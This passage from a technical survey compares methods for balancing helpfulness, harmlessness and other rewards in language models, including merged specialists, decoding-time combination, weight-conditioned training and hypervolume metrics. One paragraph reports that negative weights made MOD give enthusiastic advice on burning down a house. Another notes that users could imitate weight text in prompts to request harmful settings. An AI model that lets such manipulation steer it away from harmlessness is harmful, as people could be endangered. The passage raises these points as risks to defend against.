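The experiments used LLaMA-7B to compare averaged models with models trained separately at several weights. The score was the area between each method's Pareto front and an ideal point, so smaller is better. On news summaries, with rewards for completeness and factual accuracy, averaging scored 0.367 and separate training scored 0.340. Averaging was slightly better on Reddit posts, at 1.176 against 1.186, and the two tied at 0.140 on image captions.

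Most of the other language tests provide less evidence about conflicting objectives, because their reward models all judged whether an answer was adequate. A harder test used models that each specialized in locating small, medium or large objects in images. Averaging these models equally only matched the performance of the starting model.

### Mixing proportions are not reward weights

If the second hypothesis holds, Lemma 1 of the paper guarantees that for every set of reward weights, some mixing proportions give an optimal model, but not that those proportions equal the weights. Setting them equal came close to the best result on image captions, but Shi and colleagues warn that the relation between proportions and weights is complicated. They also prove that with a KL penalty, the optimal model may not be an average of the trained models.

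An example from Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, shows both problems. Suppose a model has only two parameters, x and y, and the rewards are

r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)² and r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)²

The specialists are at (1, 1) and (3, −1). The table compares ways of combining them when both rewards have a weight of 0.5.

| Model | Parameters | r₁ | r₂ | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
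| True optimum | (2, −0.6) | −3.56 | −1.64 | −2.60 |
| Specialists averaged 50:50 | (2, 0) | −2.00 | −5.00 | −3.50 |
| Specialists averaged 29:71 | (2.43, −0.43) | −4.08 | −1.63 | −2.86 |
| Bone Soups | (2, −0.58) | −3.51 | −1.69 | −2.60 |

The second reward is four times as sensitive to y, so the best y is close to the second specialist's value, while the best x is halfway between the two. An average can't match both because it mixes the specialists in the same proportions for each parameter. The best proportions, 29:71, recover most of the loss but not all of it. Rame and colleagues prove that their hypotheses hold approximately for quadratic rewards of this kind, but the approximation can be rough, as it is in this example.

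### Bone Soups: training on mixed rewards first

Bone Soups replaces the specialists with "backbone" models, each trained on a mixture of all the rewards. Each mixture gives one reward a dominant share d of the weight and divides the rest equally among the others. With d = 0.6 in the example, the backbones are at (1.8, −0.45) and (2.2, −0.71), already close to the optimum.

The developer then solves for the mixing proportions that reproduce the desired reward weights. With two objectives,

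m₁ = (w₁ + d − 1) / (2d − 1)

With d at 0.7 and a weight of 0.6 on the first reward, the proportions are 0.75 and 0.25. When Xie and colleagues skipped this conversion and used the reward weights directly as proportions, the backbones did worse than ordinary averaging on one of three pairs of objectives and only slightly better on the other two.

For weights more extreme than the backbones' own, the formula gives a negative proportion, so the developer is extrapolating. In the example, putting all the weight on the first reward gives proportions of 3 and −2 and a model at (1, 0.06). Its first reward is −0.87, while the ordinary specialist scores 0. A company that might want a model weighted almost entirely toward harmlessness should therefore use a larger d or train that model directly.

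With Llama-2 7B, the hypervolume for helpfulness and harmlessness was 1.24 for Bone Soups, 1.06 for averaged specialists and 1.08 for combined predictions. Part of this lead may come from moving each merged model further from the starting model, which acts like a weaker KL penalty. Xie and colleagues tuned the size of this move on validation data, while the other methods kept their published settings. Choosing d also takes compute, since they tried three values in runs of 20 percent of the full length.

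### Interference between merged models

Specialists can also undo one another's changes when combined. Two papers from one research group propose nearly opposite ways to prevent this during training.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Value Alignment for LLMs via Value Decorrelation and Extrapolation*, try to make the specialists' parameter changes independent. They train the first specialist with ordinary DPO, then train each later one with an added penalty for statistical dependence between its parameter changes and those of the earlier specialists. When merging, they also let each proportion vary between 0 and 1 without requiring the proportions to sum to 1. Proportions of (1, 1) apply twice the total change of (0.5, 0.5), much as halving β would.

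On LLaMA2-7B, plain merging scored −0.14 on helpfulness and 0.10 on harmlessness. Decorrelation raised these scores to 1.56 and 0.52, and the freer proportions raised them to 1.66 and 0.61. However, the group's next paper reports 1.62 and −0.01 for plain merging with the same base model, dataset and main training settings. The test prompts differ, but that can hardly explain such a large gap in helpfulness. The plain merge in the first paper was probably poor, so the gain in harmlessness is more credible than the gain in helpfulness.

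*VC-Soup* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) filters the training data instead. It standardises the rewards, then computes how much better the preferred response in each preference pair scores on each reward. It then takes the cosine between this list of gaps and a list of ones. Gaps of (1, 1) give a cosine of 1, (1, −0.5) gives 0.32 and (1, −1) gives 0. A threshold of about 0.7 keeps only pairs in which both rewards favour the preferred response.

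| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness specialist | 2.37 | −2.56 |
| Harmlessness specialist | −1.62 | 1.12 |
| The two merged | 1.62 | −0.01 |
| Helpfulness specialist, filtered data | 2.10 | 0.12 |
| Harmlessness specialist, filtered data | 1.25 | 0.71 |
| The two filtered specialists merged | 2.20 | 0.57 |

Filtering accounts for much of the improvement, since the filtered helpfulness specialist alone beats the ordinary merged model on both rewards. Filtering also narrows the range of trade-offs, as Li and colleagues found when they removed conflicting pairs. The ordinary specialists are 4.0 points apart on helpfulness, while the filtered ones are only 0.85 apart. A company that needs a harmlessness level of 1 could use one of the ordinary specialists, but neither filtered specialist reaches that level.

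Decorrelation pushes the cosine similarity between the specialists' parameter changes towards zero, while filtering raises it. The group presents both effects as evidence of less interference, so cosine similarity is a poor test of whether two models will merge well.

Measured reward levels are a better guide. In a test with honesty as a third objective, Xu and colleagues found that a model merged from three ordinary specialists scored −1.38 on harmlessness, down from −0.52 before any fine-tuning. The honesty specialist alone scored higher than the merged model on all three rewards.

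### Multiplying the specialists' probabilities

Multi-objective decoding (MOD), from Shi and colleagues, leaves the parameters alone and combines the specialists' predictions. It relies on the product rule described earlier, which holds when each specialist is the exact optimum for its own reward, with the same β and reference model. Each specialist's probability for a response is then π_ref × exp(rᵢ / β) / Zᵢ. Raising these probabilities to the power of their weights and multiplying them gives

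π₁^w₁ × π₂^w₂ × … = π_ref^(w₁ + w₂ + …) × exp(w·r / β) / (Z₁^w₁ × Z₂^w₂ × …)

The weights sum to 1, so the reference probability appears exactly once. The Z terms are the same for every response to the prompt, so they cancel when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. The result is π_w, the optimal policy for the collective reward. Unlike the coefficients in parameter averaging, the exponents here are the reward weights.

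In the four-response example, the product at equal weights gives the careful answer B a probability of 0.54, although neither specialist gives it more than 0.30. Averaging the specialists' probabilities would give B only 0.26, and the resulting model would mostly produce either the full answer or the refusal.

The specialists must be trained with the same β. If one was trained at 0.1 and another at 0.2, equal exponents give the first reward twice the intended relative weight. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) shows how to change β after training by including the reference model in the product. If the specialists' exponents sum to s and the reference model's exponent is 1 − s, the result is the optimum for β/s. With s at 10, however, a 7-billion-parameter chat model began to run words together.

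### Why mixing token by token is only approximate

The derivation applies to whole responses, but there are far too many possible responses to rescale their probabilities. MOD therefore multiplies the specialists' probabilities for the next token, picks the highest-scoring token and repeats. This ignores whether the specialists will give similar probabilities to later tokens.

Suppose both specialists start half their responses with "Here" and half with "You". After "Here" they continue identically. After "You" there are two possible continuations, and each specialist gives a different one 99 percent of the time. At equal weights, responses sampled from the product over whole responses start with "You" only 17 percent of the time, because the specialists disagree about how to continue after "You". Responses sampled from the token-by-token product start with "You" half the time.

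Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, found this effect in GPT-2. They combined its predictions for two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", which should favour people who are both physicists and authors. The token-by-token product gave too much probability to "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan". As a check, they scored 200 completions with a prompt that asked directly for a physicist and author. Those scores correlated at 0.958 with the whole-response product and 0.090 with the token-by-token product.

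Their remedy, sequential Monte Carlo, keeps several partial responses at once. It weights each by the ratio of two quantities, the product of the models' probabilities for the text so far and the probability with which the method generated that text. It then copies the promising ones and drops the rest. The result approaches the whole-response product as the number of partial responses grows. In tests on tasks such as writing database queries, a closer approximation to the product generally went with higher accuracy. But the experiments used ten partial responses, which adds considerably to an already large amount of computation.

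Imperfect specialists are another source of error. Shi and colleagues bound the loss in reward by 2e^C × L, where L is the largest error in any response's log-probability and C limits how far the specialists have moved from the reference model. This bound is small only when the specialists are nearly perfect. An error of 0.01 per token adds up to 3 over 300 tokens, which makes the bound at least 6 reward points.

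### What MOD achieves and what it costs

Even so, MOD usually beats parameter averaging. With three equally weighted objectives on a Llama-2 7B assistant, its overall reward was 12.8 percent higher than parameter averaging's. It did worse than multi-objective RLHF at balancing harmlessness with humour, and slightly worse than MODPO on BeaverTails. Shi and colleagues couldn't measure MOD's KL divergence from the reference model, because MOD picks tokens greedily and doesn't define a policy to sample from. Some of its gains may come from moving further from that model.

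MOD can also combine models of different sizes, as long as they divide text into the same tokens. Shi and colleagues combined a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter chat models. With a weight of 0.75 on the coding model, the combination solved 45.1 percent of coding problems, up from 41.7 percent for the coding model alone, and was also better at reasoning and less toxic. With equal weights, it solved only 22.0 percent, fewer than any of the three models solved alone. The optimality proof doesn't apply to this combination because the models had different starting points and training methods.

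The method needs enough memory for every specialist, or for one base model and a small LoRA adapter per objective. Each token also requires a prediction from every specialist. In a two-objective test in *MATO* (Luo, Vu and colleagues, 2026), MOD took 0.12 seconds per token, compared with 0.05 for a single trained model.

Anyone who can set the weights can also make them negative. With weights of 5 on helpfulness and −4 on harmlessness, MOD produced enthusiastic advice on burning down a house, while parameter averaging only repeated the word "Start". A specialist trained to be harmless also contains the information needed to produce harmful text, so a company that offers adjustable weights must enforce limits on the server.

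### MATO: adjusting the weights during generation

MATO uses prompts instead of specialists. It runs one model several times for each token, each time with a different objective described in the prompt, such as "use concise language". In place of a reward, it uses the log-ratio between the model's probabilities with and without the description. It then multiplies the probabilities from the different prompts, much as MOD multiplies those from its specialists.

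It also changes the weights after every token. If Rₖ is the total substitute reward so far for objective k, the new weight is proportional to

wₖ × exp(−Rₖ / τ)

where wₖ is the weight the user asked for and τ controls how far the weights may move. With equal starting weights and τ at 1, the value Luo and colleagues used, totals of 2 and 1 change the weights to 0.27 and 0.73. An objective that is falling behind therefore gains influence.

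This rule suits a user who wants every preference respected, but it changes what the weights mean. If a user asks for weights of (0.8, 0.2), the two objectives get equal weight once the first leads by 1.4, and after that the first gets less weight than the second. The totals also depend on how strongly each description affects the model, so rewording a description can change the balance. If a response has been harmless so far, the rule gives harmlessness less weight in the rest of the response, which is a safety risk.

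Luo and colleagues tested MATO on 945 questions, each with four stated preferences, and had GPT-4o score the answers from 1 to 5 on each preference. With Llama-3.1-8B, MATO averaged 4.08, against 3.97 for a prompt that listed all the preferences. The average score for the preference each answer served worst rose more, from 2.96 to 3.22. Part of the gain comes from a separate step that amplifies the combined signal at each token. In a smaller test on Qwen3-0.6B, fixing the weights lowered the average only from 2.99 to 2.88.

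On helpfulness and humour, MATO followed the requested weights better than other training-free methods, while trained methods such as MOD gave smoother Pareto fronts but generally lower rewards. MATO took 0.16 seconds per token, more than MOD, so avoiding training is worthwhile mainly when preferences change often or few people will use each combination of preferences.

### Choosing a method and catching its failures

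Each method has characteristic failures, and most of them show up in a small test.

| Method | Predictions per token | Typical sign of failure | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged specialists | 1 | A reward falls below the straight line between the specialists, or the text repeats | Score the 50:50 average first |
| Bone Soups | 1 | Extreme weights give weak results | Compare with a specialist at each end |
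| Decorrelated specialists | 1 | A later specialist is weak on its own objective | Compare it with an ordinary specialist |
| VC-Soup | 1 | Changing the weights barely changes the model | Measure the gap between the filtered specialists |
| MOD | 1 per objective | Vague or inconsistent answers, though each specialist is fluent | Read answers at middle weights |
| MATO | 1 per objective, plus 2 | Results ignore the requested weights | Log the weights during generation |

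Averaging is the natural first choice for a product with many users, because the compute it saves on every token soon outweighs a modest loss in reward. If the 50:50 average fails its test, Bone Soups is an alternative that requires new training runs but no extra compute per token. MOD makes more sense for low-volume use or for exploring trade-offs before committing to one.

Liu and colleagues recommend trying many values of β by combining predictions, then retraining only at the promising ones. In their experiments, the combined models behaved much like retrained ones. The same approach works for reward weights. If the company instead deploys combinations directly, each set of proportions produces a different model, and safety results for the specialist models don't carry over to it. The company should therefore offer users a few tested settings instead of a continuous range.

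## Training one model that takes the weights as input

When a developer combines specialists, a formula produces the intermediate trade-offs and no training run optimises them directly. A weight-conditioned model receives the weight vector along with the prompt, and it trains on intermediate weights as well as extreme ones. One set of parameters then covers every trade-off. Most methods of this kind repeat the same loop:

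1. Draw a weight vector w at random.
2. Give it to the model together with a prompt.
3. Score the model's responses on every reward.
4. Make responses with a high w·r more likely when the model receives w.

Training one model that takes the weights as input maximises the RLHF objective averaged over weight vectors. The model uses the same parameters for every weight vector w, so it may give poor responses for those that seldom appear in training. How often each w appeared wouldn't matter if the model had unlimited capacity and training time, because it could then learn the optimal policy π_w for each one separately.

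### Weights as text in the prompt

The simplest way to give the model the weights is to state them in the prompt. *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) presents MO-ODPO, which puts the weights, rounded to one decimal place, in a short instruction before the user's prompt. The model generates two responses, and the reward models, which are not given the weights, score both. The response with the higher weighted sum is treated as preferred, and the model is trained on the pair with an ordinary DPO step.

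The loss depends only on which response has the higher weighted sum of rewards. Suppose one response scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, and the other scores 0.3 and 0.7. The first has the higher sum whenever helpfulness has a weight above 0.45. Its lead is 0.05 at a weight of 0.5 and 0.49 at a weight of 0.9, but the label is the same. The model can learn to change its responses gradually with the weights only because the preferred response switches at different weights in different pairs. If the model's responses hardly differ on one of the objectives, few pairs switch. The rewards also need comparable scales, or the one that varies most will determine nearly every label.

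Gupta and colleagues used MO-ODPO to train two small versions of Google's PaLM 2 on HH-RLHF and on Reddit summaries. It produced a better Pareto front than averaged specialist models or a model trained by reinforcement learning with the same instruction. When Lee and colleagues tried MO-ODPO on LLaMA-2-7B, the reward levels barely changed with the weights, even after four epochs. They suspect that MO-ODPO needs a model that already responds well to such instructions, and PaLM 2 had been instruction-tuned. Their own method, which uses reinforcement learning, did much better. Each team ran its own version of the rival approach, so it remains unclear which training algorithm works better with weights given as text.

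### Target scores instead of weights

*Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) puts the desired reward values in the prompt. Training begins with an existing dataset of prompts and responses. The developer scores every response, standardises the scores, adds them to the prompt and fine-tunes the model to reproduce the response. The model learns, for example, what a response with a harmlessness score of 1.2 and a helpfulness score of −0.3 looks like. Bad responses are also useful for training because the prompt includes their low scores.

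Few responses in the data score well on every reward, so a second stage generates more. The developer prompts the model for the maximum score on all rewards but one, with a random target for the other. The developer then scores the new responses, drops those that fall below the 70th percentile on every reward, and fine-tunes the model on the rest and selected original data.

The user's weights must be converted to target rewards. With two objectives, Yang and colleagues set the target to the maximum for any objective with a weight of at least 0.5. Below that, the target falls linearly with the weight. If both rewards run from −2 to 2, weights of (0.7, 0.3) become targets of 2 and 0.4, and equal weights become 2 and 2. There may be no response in the data that scored 2 on both rewards, in which case the model has to extrapolate. The weights also have a different meaning from those in a collective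 reward, because the method never maximises a weighted sum.

On Llama-2 7B, Rewards-in-Context took 153 GPU hours, compared with 623 for averaging specialist models and 1,477 for five separate reinforcement learning runs. It also produced a better Pareto front than either alternative. However, the same reward models labelled the training data and scored the results, and this overlap turned out to be important.

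### Weights inside the adapter

In Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024), *Panacea*, the weights change the model's parameters. The method builds on LoRA and writes each of its trained additions as a sum of simple patterns, each multiplied by a number, its singular value, that sets its strength. Eight patterns per matrix are the same for all users. One more pattern per objective has the user's weight as its strength:

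W(w) = W₀ + C + s(w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + …)

Here W₀ is the original matrix, C is the sum of the shared patterns, Pᵢ is the pattern for objective i, and s is a scaling factor learned for each matrix. At every step, the developer draws a weight vector, inserts it into all the matrices, computes the RLHF or DPO loss for each objective, and updates the model on the weighted sum. When Zhong and colleagues fixed s in advance, every value they tried gave much worse Pareto fronts.

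The formula is linear in w, so the parameters at equal weights are the average of those at the two extremes. Panacea's parameters therefore lie on a straight line, as they do when specialists are averaged, but Panacea also trains the points in between. In the two-parameter example from Bone Soups, the true optima lie on a curve, so no straight line passes through all of them. Training on all the weights finds the line with the best average score instead of the line through the two specialists.

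Zhong and colleagues prove that Panacea recovers the whole Pareto front if the adapter can reach the best possible score for every weight vector. They consider this condition easy to satisfy, but it is almost the conclusion itself, and an adapter with ten patterns per matrix is unlikely to meet it exactly.

Panacea produced better Pareto fronts for helpfulness and harmlessness than averaged specialist models did, by a wide margin with RLHF and a small one with DPO. Zhong and colleagues also tested it on ten style objectives, such as humorous, formal and concise. They fine-tuned the model on examples of each style and measured how well it predicted more text in that style, which is weaker evidence than scores for the model's own responses.

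A newer method, LambdaMix, from *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (Karouzos and Aletras, 2026), gives each objective a full LoRA adapter and adds the adapters in proportion to the weights. During training, the same weight vector sets the adapter mixture that generates the responses and weights the rewards used to update it. Training starts at equal weights and gradually widens the range. On Qwen3.5-9B, average helpfulness varied by 1.93 points across the weights and harmlessness by 1.98. When only the mixture or only the reward weights varied during training, neither range exceeded 0.18, so both the mixture and the rewards have to depend on the weights.

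### One-shot training on recorded comparisons

A developer who has recorded comparisons on every objective can train the model without reward models or newly generated responses. In *COS-DPO*, Ren, Xiao and colleagues draw a weight vector at each step, give it to the model, and minimise the weighted sum of one DPO loss per objective. For language models, two small networks turn the weights into a mask that multiplies eight trainable vectors placed before the prompt. The weights enter as continuous numbers, so the tokeniser doesn't split a value such as "0.35" into pieces.

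The loss is the same as in DPO loss weighting, so COS-DPO is just as poorly suited to rare, severe harms.

On Alpaca-7B, training the single model took 2.4 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 26 hours for eleven separately trained models. The hypervolumes were practically equal, at 0.1689 and 0.1687. Ren and colleagues computed them from the loss on held-out comparisons, so they measure how well the models predict preferences, and the quality of the responses could still differ.

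COS-DPO can also change β after training by mixing in the reference model's predictions, as in the decoding methods described earlier. Ren and colleagues demonstrated this on models that rank search results.

### Which weights to train on

Most of these methods draw the weights from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over non-negative numbers that sum to 1. It has one positive parameter α per objective, and the density at w is proportional to

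w₁^(α₁ − 1) × w₂^(α₂ − 1) × …

When all the parameters are 1, every weight vector is equally likely. Larger values make weight vectors near the centre more likely, and smaller values make those near the extremes more likely. The table shows the size of this effect with two objectives.

| α for both objectives | First weight between 0.3 and 0.7 | First weight below 0.1 or above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
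| 0.5 | 26% | 41% |
| 1 | 40% | 20% |
| 5 | 80% | 0.2% |

Lee and colleagues found that α = 5 works for harmlessness and helpfulness but collapses the Pareto front for humour and helpfulness, where α = 0.5 restores it. Gupta and colleagues saw a similar reversal. On HH-RLHF, small values of α produced a model that was either helpful or harmless, with nothing in between, and larger values fixed this. On summaries, larger values gave nearly the same rewards at every weight.

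The strength of the conflict between objectives may explain the difference. If two objectives conflict strongly, even moderate changes in the weights change which response is best, so the model can learn the weights' effect from central values. If they conflict less, the best responses at central weights are similar, and a model that ignores the weights loses little reward. Lee and colleagues measured correlations on HH-RLHF of −0.65 between harmlessness and helpfulness and −0.35 between humour and helpfulness, which fits this explanation. With so few tasks it is only a guess, and a developer should try at least two values of α in short runs.

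### MAESTRO: letting training choose the weights

MAESTRO, which Lee and colleagues published in October 2026, adjusts α during training. It gives the weights as percentages, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", with a short description of each objective. Leaving out the descriptions narrowed the range of trade-offs at the extremes.

The usual objective averages over weight vectors, and an average can hide a badly served minority. Suppose 90 percent of the sampled weights lie in an easy region and 10 percent in a hard one. A model that scores 1.1 in the easy region and 0.4 in the hard one averages 1.03. A model that scores 1.0 and 0.5 averages only 0.95, so training prefers the first, although it is worse where the scores are lowest. MAESTRO instead aims for

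max over the model, min over α, of the average of w·L(w), with w drawn from Dirichlet(α)

where L(w) stands for the reward levels that the model reaches when it receives w. The inner minimisation is the adversary: a rule that moves α toward weights with low scores. Without limits on α, it would end up at the single worst weight vector and jump whenever that changed. Lee and colleagues therefore keep each α between 0.001 and 100, so the samples always have some spread.

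Each iteration has four steps:

1. Draw eight prompts and a weight vector for each, generate the responses and score them.
2. Convert each score to a rank statistic between 0 and 1, and compute the weighted sum for each response.
3. Adjust α so that weight vectors with low sums become more likely.
4. Draw 64 prompts with weights from the new distribution, and update the model with PPO on the ordinary weighted reward.

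The rank statistic compares a response with each of the others in its batch by applying the sigmoid function from the Bradley-Terry formula to the difference in score, and then averages the results. If three responses score 2, 0 and −1, their rank statistics are 0.92, 0.43 and 0.16. A reward with a large scale therefore can't dominate the choice of α. It can still dominate the model's own training, which uses the raw rewards, so the developer has to rescale them as usual. Replacing the rank statistic with min-max scaling barely changed the fronts.

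A model can have a low weighted score at some weights even if it has learned them well. In the four-response example, the optimal policies have a weighted reward of 0.91 with all the weight on helpfulness, 0.90 with all of it on harmlessness, and 0.62 at equal weights. Even a perfectly trained model would score lower at equal weights than at either extreme, because no response does very well on both objectives. Ranking the scores doesn't remove this effect, since a response written for an extreme weight ranks high on the only reward with any weight. A fairer measure would be how far the model falls below the best achievable score at each weight, which a developer could estimate from scored samples of the reference model.

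Lee and colleagues found much lower scores near the centre, which they take as a sign that the adversary concentrates on real conflicts. But for humour and helpfulness, central sampling was the worst of the three fixed distributions they tried, and MAESTRO beat all three, so a simple shift to the centre can't explain its advantage. It may help that sampling starts out uniform and changes gradually. Lee and colleagues describe the update as a heuristic motivated by the minimax objective, and the evidence for it is experimental.

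### Cost and results on LLaMA-2-7B

The table shows how much training each method needed for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails. The last two columns show each method's weighted reward at the weight vector where it performed worst, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Models trained | GPU hours | Worst score, harmless and helpful | Worst score, humorous and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
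| Separate RLHF runs | 11 | 101.94 | – | – |
| Rewarded Soups (averaged specialists) | 2 | 18.53 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Bone Soups | 2 | at least 18.78 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 1 | 20.12 | 0.02 | −0.05 |
| Panacea | 1 | 20.37 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| MAESTRO | 1 | 8.95 | 0.76 | 1.08 |

A separate run for a single weight vector took 9.3 hours on average, about as long as training MAESTRO, so a company that already knows its weights saves no time. The saving comes from conditioning the model on the weights, not from the adversary, because training the same model with a fixed α needs about the same computation. The adversary improves the front, though only modestly for harmlessness and helpfulness on HH-RLHF. Training time also depends heavily on the settings. Rewards-in-Context needed a quarter of the hours of averaged specialists in the experiments of Yang and colleagues, but slightly more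 hours than averaged specialists here.

MAESTRO also had the highest hypervolume on both BeaverTails pairs. On Reddit summaries, where the two rewards hardly conflict, its hypervolume was close to that of Bone Soups (1.478 against 1.470), and its worst score was lower. Lee and colleagues had to write their own version of Panacea, which may partly explain Panacea's poor results.

The single model's Pareto fronts matched or exceeded those of the eleven separate models, as Panacea's did in a similar test. If each separate run had reached its optimum, no shared model could score higher on the objective that run maximises. Zhong and colleagues suggest that learning one objective helps with another, which would mean the separate runs stopped short of what longer training could achieve.

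Conditioning on w strengthens the KL penalty relative to the rewards for any behaviour that doesn't vary with w. With two rewards, this shared behaviour is trained on each at an average weight of 0.5, whereas a specialist is trained on its one reward at full weight. The same β therefore restrains the shared behaviour twice as strongly. Halving β on HH-RLHF improved the fronts, but those runs also allowed a larger KL divergence, which may account for some of the gain.

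### New objectives and new reward models

The replies about animals to hunt came from MAESTRO. They went from a plain list, to a list with legal advice, to a refusal. Lee and colleagues also tested whether the model had learned to follow weights in general. They took a model trained on harmlessness and helpfulness and asked it for humour and helpfulness, changing only the text before the prompt. The model covered most of a Pareto front, with four to five times the range of the untrained model given the same instructions. The reverse transfer also worked.

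This is a fairly easy test. Both pairs include helpfulness, and the humour reward is higher for short, casual replies than for long explanations. A model that has learned to give less detail when helpfulness has a low weight will therefore raise its humour reward without having learned anything about humour. Transfer to two unfamiliar objectives would be more convincing.

To check for overfitting to the rewards, Lee and colleagues rescored the responses with reward models not used in training. MAESTRO stayed ahead for harmlessness and helpfulness, but the front of Rewards-in-Context collapsed on both BeaverTails and HH-RLHF. Rewards-in-Context trains a model to match the scores of particular reward models, and its original lead was measured with those same scores. It is therefore best to evaluate the method with a separate set of reward models.

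### Old base models and few objectives

MAESTRO was tested on one 7-billion-parameter model released in 2023, with responses of at most 128 tokens and two or three objectives. Most of the other methods were tested under similar limits, and results on newer models are less encouraging for weights given as text. Karouzos and Aletras gave Qwen3.5-9B the weights in its prompt and trained it on as many responses as LambdaMix used. Average helpfulness varied by only 0.30 points across the weights and harmlessness by 0.38, compared with nearly 2 points each for LambdaMix. At equal weights, LambdaMix also scored higher on both.

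The comparison didn't include MAESTRO, whose choice of training weights might have widened that range. Still, the result suggests that a developer with a recent model should compare text weights with adapters before choosing one. Text weights are simpler to serve because users with different weights can share one set of parameters. LambdaMix needs a different mixture for each weight vector, although a company that offers only a few settings can merge each mixture into the model in advance.

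### What "80 percent harmless" means

A setting of 80 percent harmless determines how much each reward score counts relative to the other, and its effect depends on the scores' scales and on β. A user might wrongly take it to mean that four responses in five are safe, or that every response is slightly unsafe. Gupta and colleagues concede that weights can guide the outcome but not guarantee it. When they asked how to use a fake identity to get a bank job, with a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, MO-ODPO advised against it and listed the risks, while the reinforcement learning model with the same weights suggested a fake résumé.

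Even the direction in which a score moves with its weight is reliable only on average. When Karouzos and Aletras tested LambdaMix on Qwen3.5-9B, changing the reward weights in steps of 0.1, average helpfulness fell once when its weight rose, and average harmlessness never did. For one question about manipulative marketing, however, the harmlessness score was 10.6 with all the weight on harmlessness, 5.8 with equal weights and 7.8 with no weight on harmlessness.

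He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, try to give the weights a direct meaning. Their method, MOC, adds a penalty when the model's reward levels differ too much from the weights, so that weights of (0.8, 0.2) should produce levels near 0.8 and 0.2. In a toy game about gathering wood and catching fish, a single MOC policy followed the requested proportions, while policies trained separately on weighted sums mostly pursued one of the two. For a company, a model with levels of 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.5 for harmlessness is better than one with 0.8 and 0.2, but with these weights the penalty pushes the model toward the second. The rewards must also share a scale on which such targets make sense.

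It is more practical to measure the reward levels at each setting and describe the settings to users by what the model does, for example "adds safety advice" or "declines risky requests". The company should also decide who can change them. Yang and colleagues warn that malicious users could request harmful targets, and if the model reads its settings as text, a user might imitate that text in a prompt. Filters can catch some of these attempts. A company can also train only on weights it would deploy, so that the model is never trained with zero weight on harmlessness.

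## Comparing the resulting models and choosing one

Separate training runs, merged specialists and weight-conditioned models all give the developer a family of models to choose from, one for each weight vector. Researchers usually summarise a family with one number, most often its hypervolume. That number helps compare training methods, but a developer releases only one model or a few, and a family with an excellent hypervolume can contain a poor model at the weights the developer wants.

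### Hypervolume

With two rewards, hypervolume is an area. The developer picks a reference point that is worse than every model on both rewards, draws a rectangle from it to each model's reward levels, and measures the area the rectangles cover, counting overlaps once.

In the four-response example, the optimal policies for weights of (0.8, 0.2), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.8) have levels of (0.835, 0.359), (0.644, 0.590) and (0.362, 0.800). With the origin as the reference point, the first rectangle has an area of 0.835 × 0.359 = 0.300. The second adds only the part above the first, 0.644 × (0.590 − 0.359) = 0.149, and the third adds 0.362 × (0.800 − 0.590) = 0.076, so the hypervolume is about 0.52.

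According to the survey *The Hypervolume Indicator* (2020), the main strength of hypervolume is that if one set of models dominates another, it always gets the higher value. No other common type of measure guarantees this. However, *Multiplicative Approximations, Optimal Hypervolume Distributions, and the Choice of the Reference Point* (2013) explains that with many objectives, the exact calculation becomes so slow that researchers estimate hypervolume by random sampling.

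The choice of reference point can decide the result. A common rule, which *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) follows, is to set the reference point a tenth of the range beyond the worst value on each objective. For the three models this gives (0.315, 0.315). With the origin as the reference point, the two outer models together have a hypervolume of 0.46 and the middle model alone has 0.38. With the new point, the hypervolumes are 0.04 and 0.09, so the ranking reverses. Lee and colleagues apply a similar rule to the worst values of all the methods they compare, so adding one bad method changes every method's hypervolume, and hypervolumes from different papers are therefore not comparable.

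Hayes and colleagues advise against using hypervolume because it doesn't correspond to anything a user values. Adding one model at an extreme can raise it a lot even if nobody wants that model, and *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022) warns that this effect can be very large when there are many objectives. Adding a useful model close to existing ones barely raises it. In Hayes and colleagues' reservoir problem, one training step nearly doubled the expected benefit to users but raised hypervolume by only 30 percent.

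### Scores at the requested weights

Hypervolume also does not depend on which weights produced which model. Suppose a weight-conditioned model has learned to apply the weights in reverse, so that a request for (0.8, 0.2) produces levels of (0.362, 0.800) and a request for (0.2, 0.8) produces (0.835, 0.359). Its hypervolume is still 0.52, but a user who asks mainly for helpfulness gets mostly refusals.

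The weighted score at the requested weights distinguishes the correct family from the reversed one. The developer gives the model a weight vector w, measures the resulting levels L(w) and computes w·L(w). The correct family scores 0.74, 0.62 and 0.71 at its three weight vectors, an average of 0.69. The reversed family scores 0.45, 0.62 and 0.45, an average of 0.51. Lee and colleagues call this average the inner product, and *UniARM* (2026) also reports it next to hypervolume.

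Hayes and colleagues define a more generous version, in which the user picks the best model in the family for each w. Both families then score 0.69. The difference between the two versions is how much a family loses because its settings don't match its behaviour. The developer can recover that loss without training by measuring the levels at each setting and relabelling the settings.

An average can hide poor performance at some weights, so Lee and colleagues also report the lowest weighted score on their grid, which is 0.62 for the correct family and 0.45 for the reversed one. As with MAESTRO's adversary, a low score at intermediate weights may only mean that the objectives conflict there. Maximum utility loss, a measure from Hayes and colleagues, is fairer because it compares the family's score at each weight with the best possible score at that weight and takes the largest shortfall. The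 best possible score is usually unknown, so they suggest substituting the score of the best model from all the families under comparison.

These measures can disagree completely. The table shows Lee and colleagues' results on Reddit summaries, using rewards for summary quality and faithfulness. The last column is the gap between the best-served and worst-served weights, and a smaller gap is supposed to be better.

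| Method | Hypervolume | Average weighted score | Worst weighted score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 0.92 | 0.33 | −0.27 | 1.96 |
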